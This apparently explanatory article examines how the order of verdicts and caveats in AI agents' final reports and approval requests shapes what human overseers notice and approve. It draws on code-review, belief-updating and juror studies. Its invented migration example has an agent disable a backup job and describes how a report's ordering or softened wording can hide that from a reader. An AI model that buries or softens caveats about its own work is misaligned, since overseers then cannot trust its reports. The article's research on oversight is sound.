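# The order of information in AI agent reports and its effect on human oversight

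## What does an overseer of an AI agent read, and what could its order change?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as editing files, running commands or browsing the web. An agent fixing a bug, for example, opens the code, changes it, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again, perhaps dozens of times. The overseer is the person who must accept, reject or correct an agent's work or its proposed action, and is usually the user. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes this as a double role, because the user pursues their own goal with the agent and also has to judge whether its steps are accurate, safe and appropriate.

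Overseers mostly judge an agent's work by reading about it. What they read may put the good news before the bad, the bad before the good, or both in the order in which things happened. Whether this order affects what overseers notice, believe and approve depends largely on how people read, and much of the evidence comes from older research on reading, reviewing and warnings that did not involve agents.

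### The log, the final report and the approval request

The log records, in order, the actions the agent took and the results it received, including commands, opened files and error messages. It is the fullest account an overseer can get, but it is hard to read. Mitchell and colleagues describe the material as dense, lengthy, fast-growing and scattered across components that can change or disappear. Many products therefore build a trace from the run, a display of steps, explanations and screenshots that a person can scroll through.

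The final report is the closing message in which an agent tells the user what it did and what resulted. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, a guide for people who build products on that model, recommends instructing the model to answer "what happened" or "what did you find" in its first sentence after finishing, with supporting detail afterwards. The guide also asks for failed tests and skipped steps to be reported plainly, but it doesn't specify where in the message they should go. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* recommends putting the key points first and treating the final answer as the user's first look at the work, since the interface collapses the agent's running commentary once the answer appears. Both guides aim for a message that a newcomer can follow. Neither discusses whether people who read such a message then check the work more or less carefully.

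An approval request is a prompt for a person to allow or refuse an action before the agent carries it out. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), it usually includes a plain description of the action, a coloured marker for how hard the action would be to undo, buttons to approve, reject or modify it, and a panel that opens to show the agent's reasons and earlier steps. Actual prompts can contain much less. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes prompts that give a command without describing its effects. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but whoever approves it authorises any code in the script.

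An overseer reads an approval request before the agent acts, and can prevent the action by refusing it. The final report comes after the work is done, when rejecting the work may mean undoing it, if that is still possible. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) accordingly gives separate advice for approvals and final reports.

Three kinds of statement in a report matter most for oversight. The verdict gives the overall outcome, such as "done, all tests pass". A caveat limits the verdict by reporting a failure, an assumption, an unchecked part or a risk. The action summary describes the steps the agent took. A sentence can belong to two of these kinds, which makes their order harder to study. For example, "I turned off the alarm" is part of the action summary, but it is also a caveat if the alarm should be on.

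### Why so much rests on a short text

Agents used to work in short bursts that a patient user could follow. Anthropic now warns developers who move to Claude Fable 5 that a single request on a hard task can take many minutes, and that an autonomous run can last hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from the evaluation organisation METR, that public models are rapidly getting better at skills relevant to AI research. They add that these skills are getting harder to measure.

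The volume of output has also grown. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that spent 28.7 hours on a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and an earlier project in which dozens of agents and one researcher wrote 13 million lines of code in 11 days. Reading those lines at one per second, eight hours a day, would take about 450 days. Nobody had to, because the agents wrote in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Most work has no such checker, and no program can certify, for example, that switching off a particular backup was sensible.

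*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats approving every step as impossible once action chains grow long, and recommends human decisions at chosen checkpoints, review in batches and help from other AI systems. *Let the Agent Do It* (2026) found that software practitioners set limits in advance, follow the run as it happens or review the result afterwards, and that how closely they look depends on risk, trust and time pressure. Some users switch approval prompts off altogether because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds in a session. The final report may be the only text such a user reads before accepting the agent's work.

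### One migration in three orders

Here is an invented example. A small company asks an agent to move its customer database to a new server. The agent does so, and 212 of 214 automatic tests pass. Along the way it has disabled one backup job. Its final report consists of five sentences, which could stand in any of these orders:

- Verdict first: "The database migration is complete. I copied the tables to the new server. I switched the application over. 212 of 214 tests pass. I disabled one backup job."
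- Caveat first: "I disabled one backup job. 212 of 214 tests pass. The database migration is complete. I copied the tables to the new server. I switched the application over."
- Chronological: "I copied the tables to the new server. I disabled one backup job. I switched the application over. 212 of 214 tests pass. The database migration is complete."

An overseer in a hurry might read only the first sentence. If the verdict comes first, they will believe the job is done and have no reason to look further. If the caveat comes first, they will know that something about the backups needs attention but not whether the migration worked. If the report is chronological, they will learn about a routine step but not the outcome.

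A reader who skims only the first and last sentences of the verdict-first report learns about both the completion and the disabled backup, because the caveat comes last. In the chronological report, this reader misses the backup job, which is in the middle, and sees a reassuring ending. In the caveat-first report, they learn about the backup job and the switch of the application, but not the verdict. Whether leading with the verdict hides the bad news therefore depends on where the report puts the bad news and how the person reads.

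The harder case is an overseer who reads all five sentences, and so has the same facts whichever version they got, but might still judge them differently. The two failures in "212 of 214" could look like minor unfinished work if the overseer has just read "complete", or like part of a pattern if they have just read about a disabled backup. Psychologists call it primacy when what people read first influences them more, and recency when what they read last does. The two would influence the migration's overseer in opposite directions.

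Reordering the report cannot add information that it leaves out. The overseer would want to know which two tests fail, why the agent disabled the backup job and whether it plans to turn the job back on. The answers, if they exist, are in the log, so an important effect of the report's order may be to make the overseer more or less likely to open the log.

### What order is not

Four other features of a report can have effects that look like effects of order, and real reports tend to differ in all four at once.

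Omission is the clearest example of a problem that reordering can't fix. If the agent leaves out the sentence about the backup job, rearranging the other four won't restore it. How much of a run agents' reports mention is a separate question. But a reader who stops early misses a late sentence just as if it had been omitted, which is one reason people confuse order with omission.

Length is harder to separate from order, because it affects whether readers reach a given position. The backup job comes last in a report of five sentences and could also come last in one of fifty, but far fewer readers will get to it in the longer report. If a study compares a short verdict-first summary with a long chronological log, it varies both length and order, so we can't tell from its results which of them helped.

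Visual emphasis can override the order of the text. If the fifth sentence is in red, many readers will see it first. Similarly, the coloured risk marker in an approval request draws the eye to the danger of an action wherever the marker appears on the screen.

An agent can change the wording of a report without changing its order or facts. "212 of 214 tests pass" implies that two tests fail, but it sounds almost like a verdict, while "two tests fail" sounds like a caveat. "Paused" is gentler than "disabled", and it also implies that someone will restart the job.

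A clean test of order would show different people the same sentences, with the same formatting, in different orders. Such tests are rare, partly because sentences in natural prose often depend on earlier ones; a sentence that begins with "however" has to follow something. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports a partial test. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces to decide on approval requests. Two of the interfaces contained identical facts. One presented them as a chronological log, and the other as a ledger that linked related events and stated their combined consequence just above the decision buttons. This comparison holds the amount of information constant but mixes order with emphasis and wording, since the ledger highlights certain events and joins them in a new sentence.

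### What counts as good oversight

Oversight quality means how well a person stops bad work and lets good work through, how much effort this takes, and how well-founded their confidence is. Hossain and colleagues' main measure is the unsafe approval rate, the share of harmful or faulty proposals that a person approves. They pair it with the legitimate approval rate, the share of sound proposals approved, because an interface could lower the unsafe approval rate just by making people reject everything. The table gives invented figures for five overseers who each decide on 100 unsafe and 100 sound proposals.

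| Overseer | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Approves everything | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Checks, leans neither way | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Checks, leans towards refusing | 9% | 63% | 77% |
| Checks, leans towards approving | 37% | 91% | 77% |

An overseer should be judged on both how many unsafe actions they approve and how many legitimate ones. Counting only unsafe approvals would give a perfect score to an overseer who refuses everything, even though that blocks all of the agent's good work. An overseer who approves everything would get the best score if only legitimate approvals counted.

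The last three overseers differ in a subtler way. They are about equally good at telling bad proposals from good ones, and they differ in which way they lean when in doubt. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that began with tasks such as spotting a faint signal in noise, separates these two things. Sensitivity is the ability to tell good from bad. Bias, also known as the criterion or threshold, is the tendency to lean to yes or to no. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied the theory to the detection of inaccurate and unfair AI outputs, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) uses the standard formulas for people who correct AI-assisted work:

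$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

For approvals, $H$ is the share of unsafe proposals that the overseer refuses, and $F$ is the share of sound proposals they refuse. The function $z$ converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes 0.84. The overseer who leans neither way has $H = 0.80$ and $F = 0.20$, so their sensitivity $d'$ is about 1.7 and their bias $c$ is 0. The one who leans towards refusing has $H = 0.91$ and $F = 0.37$. Their sensitivity is also about 1.7, but their $c$ is −0.5, and a negative $c$ means a readiness to refuse. For the overseer who refuses everything, both shares are 100% and $z$ is infinite. The usual correction adds half a case to each count of refusals and one to each total, and sensitivity is then exactly zero.

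Putting the caveat first in reports like the database one might make people refuse more often. If they refuse good and bad work alike more often, even when the caveat is trivial, the order has shifted their bias without making them better at telling the two apart. If the extra refusals are mostly of bad work, the order has improved their sensitivity. Unsafe approvals would drop in both cases, so a study that records only those can't distinguish between them.

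A lean towards approval or refusal can be correct. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a formula in which the best threshold for refusing depends on how common errors are and what is at stake in each kind of decision. If 19 proposals in 20 are sound, and a wrong refusal matters as much as a wrong approval, the overseer should refuse only when the evidence is at least 19 times likelier to come from a faulty proposal than from a sound one. If a wrong approval matters 19 times as much as a wrong refusal, as it easily could with backups, the required ratio falls to one. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models people who take advice from an AI, and finds that leaning towards acceptance helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt when it is less accurate.

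A shift of this kind can occur without a significant change in overall accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people look at sets of 16 words and judge whether a given theme was present. Some worked alone, some received a yes-or-no recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence with AI help but got no recommendation. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. But all the groups that received a recommendation needed less evidence to say that a theme was present, with a criterion 0.19 to 0.34 lower than for people who worked alone. People who knew more about the task had better sensitivity but were not protected from the shift. The experiment varied whether people received a verdict but not where it appeared, so it is evidence that verdicts can shift thresholds, but not about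 where a verdict should be placed.

An approval decision doesn't show whether the overseer noticed the error. An overseer can reject the migration because they dislike the new server, without ever noticing the backup job, and this would count as a success. Researchers therefore also measure error detection, meaning whether the person can point to what is wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes whether a cue is accessible to the overseer from whether the overseer detects it. A caveat in the fifth sentence of a report can easily be accessible but go undetected. Time also matters, since people may abandon an arrangement that takes them twice as long when they are busy.

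The remaining measure is how well confidence matches accuracy. It is commonly measured with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between how sure a person was and whether they were right (1) or wrong (0), averaged over many decisions. Someone who is 90% sure scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong, so lower is better. An overseer who doubts their own approval may go back and open the log, while one who is wrongly certain has no reason to. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the traces that people use to check an agent. Participants reported more confidence in their decisions, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

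## Why would order change what a reader notices and believes?

In a report like the one on the database migration, order can make an overseer miss a caveat or give it too little weight. These mistakes need different remedies. The caveat should come early if readers run out of attention, but some psychological evidence suggests it may have more influence at the end if they read the whole report.

### How far a reader gets

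Suppose that after each paragraph a reader carries on with probability $q$ and otherwise stops. To reach paragraph $n$ they must carry on $n-1$ times, so

$$P(\text{reaches paragraph } n) = q^{\,n-1}$$

If a reader has a probability $q = 0.8$ of continuing from each paragraph to the next, the probability of reaching a caveat in paragraph 8 is $0.8^7$, or about 0.21. Moving the same caveat to paragraph 2 raises the probability to 0.8, so almost four times as many readers see it.

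Small differences in $q$ compound. A more patient reader, with $q = 0.95$, reaches paragraph 8 about 70% of the time. The order may also affect $q$, because a busy person is more likely to read on after "I disabled one backup job" than after "The database migration is complete". If the reassuring opening lowered $q$ to 0.7, only 8% of readers would reach paragraph 8. If the worrying one raised it to 0.9, 48% would. These values are invented, but they show that an opening sentence could matter a good deal by changing how much people read.

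The formula assumes that people read from top to bottom and then stop, which is too simple. Some jump to the end. Others keep going but pay less attention to what comes later, and so remember it less well, which psychologists call attention decrement. Working memory, the limited store that holds information during a task, may also fill up. In both cases, the reader sees the late caveat, but it has little effect. This decline happens within a single reading, unlike habituation, which builds up over many warnings.

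### Code review as a test of attention

The best field evidence comes from programmers. Before a change goes into a shared program, colleagues usually inspect it and leave comments. GitHub, the most popular site for this, lists the changed files in each proposed change, or pull request, alphabetically. A file called "Controller" comes before one called "Model" regardless of which contains the mistake. Alphabetical order is therefore a partial substitute for randomly shuffling the files in an experiment.

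Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, collected 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects. Only 26,685 of these pull requests had any review comments from people. Among pull requests with two to ten files, the first files received the most comments and the last files the fewest. The rank correlation between a file's relative position and its number of comments was −0.203, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect decline. The correlation was weaker, at −0.152, for only the code as first submitted and the comments on that version.

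Later files might get fewer comments for reasons other than their position. Test files, for example, tend to come late in the alphabet, and reviewers comment on them less anyway. Comments also increase with the size of the change and the number of commenters. The researchers included all of these factors in a statistical model, along with the number of deleted lines. They also removed comments by bots and counted only the first comment in each discussion, since the length of an argument is a poor measure of how carefully people read the file. In the two-part model, later files were less likely to get any comment, and those that did got fewer. The fitted coefficients imply that the odds of any comment were roughly a quarter lower for the last of ten files than for the first.

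The decline looks steeper, at around 16% per file, in a reanalysis of the same data, Shape of Code's *Impact of number of files on number of review comments* (2022). If readers had a 0.84 probability of continuing past each paragraph, about 30% would reach paragraph 8. But comment counts are an imperfect measure of reading, because a careful reviewer who finds nothing wrong leaves no comment, and the files at the end might have fewer problems.

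Fregnan and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which they knew where the mistakes were. Volunteers reviewed a change of five short files, with one defect in the first file and another in the last. For about half of the volunteers, the researchers swapped the two defective files. They renamed the files so that the list stayed alphabetical either way, and didn't tell the volunteers that there were defects.

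One defect was an unhandled corner case. The documentation promised a 10% discount to customers at membership levels 2 to 4, but the code left out level 2. The other defect was a missing "break", the instruction that stops a program from continuing into the next case in a list. Without it, the code doubled the shipping cost for British customers.

| Defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
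|---|---|---|
| Unhandled corner case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing "break" | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The difference for the corner case is statistically significant. The paper reports it as 64% lower odds of detection, which is the same result as the fall from 61% to 36%, because odds are the number of people who found the defect divided by the number who didn't. The smaller difference for the missing "break" could easily be chance.

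Fregnan and colleagues suggest that the two defects take different amounts of effort to find. A reviewer has to compare the code with its documentation to find the corner case, whereas an experienced programmer can spot a missing "break" from the look of the code. This is plausible, but the experiment is too small to establish it. Position made a difference of 25 percentage points for one defect and 9 for the other, and with about 50 people in each group, chance could produce a gap like that even if position affected both defects equally. If the explanation is right, it matters for agent reports, because "I disabled one backup job" is alarming only to someone who stops to think about what the job was for.

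The volunteers had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1, which fits the idea that attention declines. The experiment may understate the decline, because the analysis excludes everyone who didn't finish, presumably including some of the people whose attention ran out soonest. It also excludes those who left no remarks and spent under ten minutes on the review, so it covers only 106 of the 372 people who opened the study.

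Most participants (73%) said that the corner case's place in the list had made no difference to whether they found it. Programmers seem more willing to believe that order is a problem in general. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) describes a survey of 1,355 developers in which 64% were worried or unsure whether the default file order made them miss bugs. Overseers might similarly agree that order matters but deny that it affected their last approval, so asking them is a poor way to find out whether it did.

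A late position harms some material more than other material. Slides from a talk by Bacchelli, one of the experiment's authors, published by Never Work in Theory (2022), describe a study that varied whether reviewers saw the main code or its tests first. Reviewers found bugs in the main code equally often in both orders, but they were 250% more likely to find the bug in the tests when the tests came first. Perhaps reviewers keep some attention for what they consider the main work, so a late position mainly harms what they consider secondary. If so, caveats are at risk, because they tend to look secondary.

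Follow-up studies of real projects find effects in the same direction, but small ones. In *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process*, Bagirov, Derakhshanfar and colleagues (2023) examined 51,566 reviews from IntelliJ IDEA, a large commercial programming tool. After they excluded reviews with a single file or no comments on files, 9,475 remained, and the correlation between position and comments in these was −0.121. They also compared alphabetical order with a random shuffle, using a score that averages 1 divided by the position of the first commented file. The score would be 1 if that file always came first and 0.5 if it always came second. Alphabetical order scored 0.537 and the shuffle 0.491. Since alphabetical order should be unrelated to which files have problems, the researchers interpret the difference as a small bias towards whatever comes first.

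Bagirov and colleagues also calculated how the files would have ranked if the tool had listed the biggest changes first. That order scored 0.560, slightly better than the 0.538 for alphabetical order. The comparison favoured alphabetical order, because the reviewers had worked from alphabetical lists and had commented more on files near the top. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) avoids this problem by reporting a live trial, in which 29 expert reviewers left 23% more comments on reordered files than on alphabetical ones and were somewhat better at identifying the files that needed attention.

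More comments don't necessarily mean fewer missed defects, though. Rahman and colleagues followed files from 330,343 pull requests to see whether the next change to each file was a bug fix, which would suggest that the reviewers had missed something. The next change was a fix for 56.7% of files in first position and 61.5% of files in thirtieth position. Only large pull requests have a thirtieth file, so the effects of size and position are hard to separate in this comparison, and the overall relation between position and later fixes was very weak. Files that later needed a fix had received slightly more comments than the others. The measure is crude, since a later fix may concern a bug that wasn't there at the time of the review, but these results make it hard to argue that reordering the file list would prevent a large share of bugs.

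Each additional file in a pull request also lowered any given file's odds of receiving a comment by about 8.7%. Length therefore seems to reduce the attention every file gets, while position determines which files get the least. A five-sentence final report takes perhaps fifteen seconds to read, so its length should reduce attention very little.

### How earlier news changes the weight of later news

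If order affects a reader who remembers all five sentences of the migration report, the earlier sentences must change how much weight the reader gives the later ones. Running out of attention can't explain the effect, since the reader took in every sentence.

The best-known order effect is anchoring, the pull of an early value or conclusion on a later judgement. *Anchoring-and-Adjustment During Affect Inferences* describes a classic study in which people's estimates of the share of African countries in the United Nations shifted towards a number from a wheel of fortune. The usual explanation is that people start from the anchor, adjust away from it, and stop too soon. If a report's opening verdict acts as an anchor, it should influence the final judgement too much, an effect called primacy.

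But anchoring can also produce recency, because the anchor may move. In 1992 the psychologists Hogarth and Einhorn published the belief-adjustment model, in which a person's current belief serves as the anchor for each new piece of evidence. In the form given by Farmer, in *Accumulating Evidence Based on Estimation Theory and Human Psychology*, and with the weight written separately, the model is

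$$S_k = S_{k-1} + w_k\,[s(x_k) - R]$$

Here $S_k$ is the strength of belief after the $k$-th item, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The item itself is $x_k$, and $s(x_k)$ is how strongly it supports or undermines the belief. $R$ is the reference point that separates good news from bad. The weight $w_k$ depends on which kind of news it is:

$$w_k = \begin{cases} \alpha\, S_{k-1} & \text{if } s(x_k) \le R \quad \text{(bad news)} \\ \beta\,(1 - S_{k-1}) & \text{if } s(x_k) > R \quad \text{(good news)} \end{cases}$$

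The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the person's sensitivity to bad and good news. The weights produce what Hogarth and Einhorn called a contrast effect. Ibrahim and Shehata explain in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* that the stronger the current belief, the more negative information reduces it and the less positive information raises it. If someone is nearly sure that the migration worked, bad news can lower their confidence much more than good news can raise it.

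For example, suppose an overseer starts undecided about whether to accept the work, so $S_0 = 0.5$. Let $R = 0$ and both sensitivities be 1. The verdict is good news with a strength of +0.6, and the caveat about the backup job is bad news with a strength of −0.6.

If the verdict comes first, its weight is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, and belief rises to $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.8$. The caveat then has a weight of 0.8, and belief falls to $0.8 - 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.32$. If the caveat comes first, belief falls to $0.5 - 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.2$. The verdict then has a weight of $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$, and belief rises to $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.68$. The same two facts leave the overseer fairly doubtful when the caveat comes last and fairly confident when the verdict comes last.

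The gap between the two results is 0.36, which is 0.6 times 0.6. When $R = 0$, good news of strength $g$ and bad news of strength $b$ produce a gap of $\alpha\beta gb$, whatever the starting belief. Order should therefore matter most when both pieces of news are strong. If both had a strength of 0.2, the gap would be only 0.04.

The model predicts no order effect for a report in which everything went well, or in which everything went badly. With $\beta = 1$, each piece of good news removes a fixed share of the remaining doubt, and it doesn't matter which share goes first. For example, items of +0.6 and +0.2 take a belief of 0.5 to 0.84 in either order. The problem arises in mixed reports, which are the ones an overseer most needs to judge correctly.

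*A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* describes a version of the model in which the reference point $R$ is the minimum strength that people expect of an argument, so weakly positive evidence can lower belief. Suppose that "212 of 214 tests pass" has a strength of +0.2, but the overseer expected at least +0.3. The result then counts as −0.1, and a belief of 0.8 falls to 0.72. An opening verdict of "complete" might raise expectations and make the test result look worse than it would have alone.

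### When the first item should win instead

The calculation above assumes that the reader updates after every item, which Hogarth and Einhorn called step-by-step responding. Readers can instead make a single judgement at the end. For a short series of simple items, Hogarth and Einhorn expected these readers to anchor on the first item and adjust too little for the rest, which produces primacy. Complicated items are hard to keep in mind until the end, so readers should fall back on updating as they go, which produces recency again.

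Long series should push back towards primacy. As evidence accumulates, people become more committed to their belief, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ decline. The migration example shows how this could reverse the result. If the sensitivity to the second item is only 0.5, the verdict-first order ends at 0.56 and the caveat-first order at 0.44, so the first item wins. In this example the order effect disappears when the second sensitivity is exactly 0.625, with recency above that value and primacy below it. The model's predictions for mixed news are:

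| Series of items | Judgement after each item | One judgement at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Short and simple | Recency | Primacy |
| Short and complex | Recency | Recency |
| Long | Pull towards primacy | Pull towards primacy |

Experiments can show the model to be wrong because it specifies in advance the conditions under which each effect should occur. Without those conditions, a model that can predict either effect could fit any result.

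Both effects have other explanations. *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* derives recency from a tendency to give too little weight to earlier beliefs when new evidence arrives. If each new item cut the weight of everything before it by 20%, the first of eight items would end with $0.8^7$, or 21%, of its original weight. The arithmetic is the same as for the reader who may stop after each paragraph, but here the opening of the report loses influence.

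Primacy may instead come from a hypothesis that people form early. In studies where people learn which events predict which, such as whether a symptom predicts a disease, some researchers found that early evidence had more influence, and others found that late evidence did. *Order effects in contingency learning* (2006) proposes that early evidence suggests a hypothesis, which people then revise too little. Primacy should therefore be weaker when people can't form a hypothesis, for example because they have to learn too many relations at once. A verdict-first report gives the reader a hypothesis at the start, and seeing an AI's conclusion before forming one's own may have the same effect. After reading "The database migration is complete", a reader could mistake the disabled backup job for a normal part of a successful migration.

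### Tests on auditors and mock jurors

Auditors collect evidence about a company's accounts piece by piece and then give an opinion, which makes them a good population for testing these ideas. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (Tubbs, Messier and Knechel, 1990) describes four experiments with 251 experienced auditors and realistic audit cases. In two experiments, the evidence was either all positive or all negative, and order had no significant effect, as the model predicts. The other two used mixed evidence, with either two or four pieces. Auditors who gave a judgement after each piece gave more weight to later evidence (a recency effect) in both of these experiments, while those who gave a single judgement at the end did so in only one.

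The paper concludes that its results support the model. That seems fair for step-by-step judgements, but the results for single final judgements are less clear. If realistic audit cases count as complex, the model predicts recency for final judgements too, but recency did not appear in one of two attempts. If that case counts as simple instead, the model predicts primacy, which the paper doesn't report either.

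A second study, *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (Tubbs, Gaeth and colleagues, 1993), tested the prediction about strength. Recency was larger when the conflicting items were further apart in value, in line with the product formula above. It also persisted after people received training in understanding the task and assessing the evidence. But the difference in value between two items was the main influence on the size of the recency effect even when both items pointed in the same direction. This goes against the simple version of the model, which predicts no order effect from two pieces of good news. Even the order of "everything works" and "most things work" might therefore affect an overseer, though both are good news.

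In criminal trials in the United States, the government gets a final rebuttal, while English rules let the defendant argue last. Some older experiments found more guilty verdicts when the incriminating testimony came first, and others found more when it came last.

*Speak Last and Step-by-Step* (Qiao and Lagnado, 2025) tested whether this disagreement comes from how the experiments asked for judgements. It gave 159 online participants a criminal case with four pieces of prosecution evidence and four pieces of defence evidence. Some participants rated the probability of guilt after every piece. Their final ratings averaged 0.67 when the prosecution came last and 0.48 when the defence did, a strong recency effect, and their verdicts shifted too. Other participants read each side's evidence as a block and rated guilt after each block. Their final ratings showed no significant order effect.

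This contradicts the model, which predicts recency for complex material in both cases. Qiao and Lagnado suggest that people who read the evidence in blocks fit it into a single story, in which the order of the two sides matters little. In a second experiment, 93 participants rated the first side's evidence piece by piece and then read the second side's evidence as a block. The final ratings were 61% with the prosecution last and 55% with the defence last, a difference that wasn't significant. Speaking last seems to have helped only when people judged the last side's evidence piece by piece. But the two groups had only 45 and 48 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

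The study also hints at the cause of recency. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs, multiplies the odds of guilt by the strength of each piece of evidence, so its result doesn't depend on the order. Qiao and Lagnado asked participants how likely each piece would be if the defendant were guilty and how likely if innocent, and used the answers to calculate what each person's next rating should be. People who judged piece by piece came close to these predictions, but order still affected their final ratings. They may have updated reasonably but rated the same evidence as stronger or weaker depending on what they had already read. Another possible explanation is that errors too small to detect individually accumulated over eight steps.

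### Verdicts and caveats in first and last place

Limited attention and belief adjustment lead to conflicting predictions about the same report. If attention runs out, a report that opens with its verdict and puts a caveat late should leave many readers too trusting, because they never reach the caveat. If readers finish the report and update their beliefs as they go, the same report should leave them doubtful, because a caveat lowers confidence more when confidence is already high. If readers form an early hypothesis from the verdict, they should again be too trusting, because they see the caveat but interpret it in light of the verdict.

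| Report | Attention runs out | Readers update as they go | First item suggests a hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict first, caveat last | Many miss the caveat and trust the work | The caveat weighs heavily and they doubt the work | The caveat looks minor and they trust the work |
| Caveat first, verdict last | Many miss the verdict and doubt the work | The verdict reassures them and they trust the work | The verdict looks premature and they doubt the work |

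Which prediction wins could depend on how long the report is. Take the verdict and caveat from the worked example, put one of them in paragraph 1 and the other further down, and fill the space between with routine steps that don't affect belief. A reader who stops early keeps the belief that the first item gave them, 0.8 or 0.2. One who reaches the second item ends at 0.32 or 0.68. If $p$ is the share of readers who get that far, the average belief is

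$$\text{verdict first: } 0.8 - 0.48p \qquad \text{caveat first: } 0.2 + 0.48p$$

The two reports are equally worrying on average when $p = 0.625$. If readers have a 0.8 probability of continuing after each paragraph, 64% reach paragraph 3 and 51% reach paragraph 4. So the verdict-first report is more worrying on average if the second item is in paragraph 2 or 3, and more reassuring if it is in paragraph 4 or later. The strengths and the reading probability are invented, so the exact crossing point is not meaningful. But a study of short reports and a study of long ones could reach opposite results and both be right.

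An average belief doesn't show how many readers missed the caveat, which matters to oversight. When the caveat is in paragraph 3, 36% of the readers of the verdict-first report don't know about the backup job, and their belief stays at 0.8. Someone who read the caveat but gave it too little weight at least knows what to ask about if something goes wrong later.

The mechanisms also differ in how well they let an overseer tell serious caveats from trivial ones. Suppose a serious caveat has a strength of −0.6 and a trivial one −0.1. In the belief-adjustment model, someone who reads the verdict and then the caveat ends at 0.32 if the caveat is serious and 0.72 if it is trivial, a difference of 0.40. If the caveat comes first, the verdict raises the two beliefs to 0.68 and 0.78, and the difference shrinks to 0.10. In the model, putting the caveat last therefore helps people who read everything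 distinguish serious caveats from trivial ones, beyond any general increase in their readiness to refuse. But readers who never reach a late caveat can't distinguish the two cases. If only 21% reach it, the average difference falls from 0.40 to about 0.08.

Experiments can separate these explanations by asking readers afterwards whether the report mentioned a disabled backup job. If order changes approvals only among people who don't remember the disabled job, attention is the likely cause. If order also changes approvals among people who do remember it, the weight they gave it must have changed. Making the report longer should strengthen the effect of limited attention. Asking for a judgement after every sentence should strengthen the recency effect, if the results with mock jurors carry over.

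Two ways of overseeing an agent differ in a similar way. A person who follows a run and answers approval requests as they come judges step by step, so the latest news may influence them too much. A person who reads a final report and then decides once is closer to the jurors who read the evidence in blocks, and may show little or no recency effect. For them, the stronger reason to care about order is that they might stop reading before the caveat.

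## Do readers find and understand more when the conclusion comes first?

Journalists, officials and military officers have long been taught to put the main point first because their readers may stop early. Anthropic and OpenAI now give much the same advice about agents' final reports. The advice is far older than the experiments on it, and most of those experiments measure how fast people find information or how well they remember it, which is only part of an overseer's job.

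### What the advice assumes about readers

A news story written as an inverted pyramid gives the most important facts first and the rest in descending order of importance. A report on a fire, for example, would start with the casualties and end with the history of the building. *Innovating Online Journalism* (Kulkarni, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) traces the form to the telegraph, which reporters used to send the main facts first. The form also suited print, because an editor short of space could cut a story from the bottom without losing anything essential.

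In *Is Digitization Turning the Inverted Pyramid Upside Down?*, Birkner and Keute (2026) used software to check whether German news articles from 1924 to 2024 answered who, what, when and where at the start. This pattern stayed stable throughout the twentieth century, under very different political regimes, and has come under pressure only in the digital era. Its persistence shows that it suited newsrooms, but not that readers learned more from it.

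An executive summary puts a long document's conclusions and recommendations at the front, for someone who has to make a decision and may not read the rest. The US military calls opening a message with its conclusion, recommendation or request "bottom line up front". The idea is older than the phrase. In 1940 Winston Churchill complained in a memo headed "Brevity" that nearly all official papers were far too long, and that people wasted energy looking for the essential points.

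Advice to put the conclusion first can rest on quite different assumptions about readers. The Australian Government Style Manual's *Inverted pyramid structure* assumes that readers' attention is highest at the start, falls in the middle and may run out at any time. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Document Organization* describes business readers who want the bottom line first and then the reasoning, so they can check that they agree with it. A good overseer is much closer to the second kind of reader, but the format doesn't make people read past the conclusion.

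The advice also doesn't settle whether the verdict or the caveat should come first. If an agent reports on a database migration in order of importance, a disabled backup job might well belong above the news that the migration is complete. Kulkarni and colleagues argue that the inverted pyramid, despite its reputation for objectivity, involves more interpretation than a chronological account because someone has to decide what is important. In a final report, the agent makes that decision about its own work. If it mistakes the disabled backup job for a minor detail, it will put the job last and still be following the advice.

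### Experiments with news stories

News is convenient for experiments on order because a writer can tell the same events either way. Sternadori's doctoral dissertation, *A Comparison Between Inverted Pyramid and Chronology*, used four stories on different topics, each in an inverted-pyramid and a chronological version. Every participant read two stories in each form.

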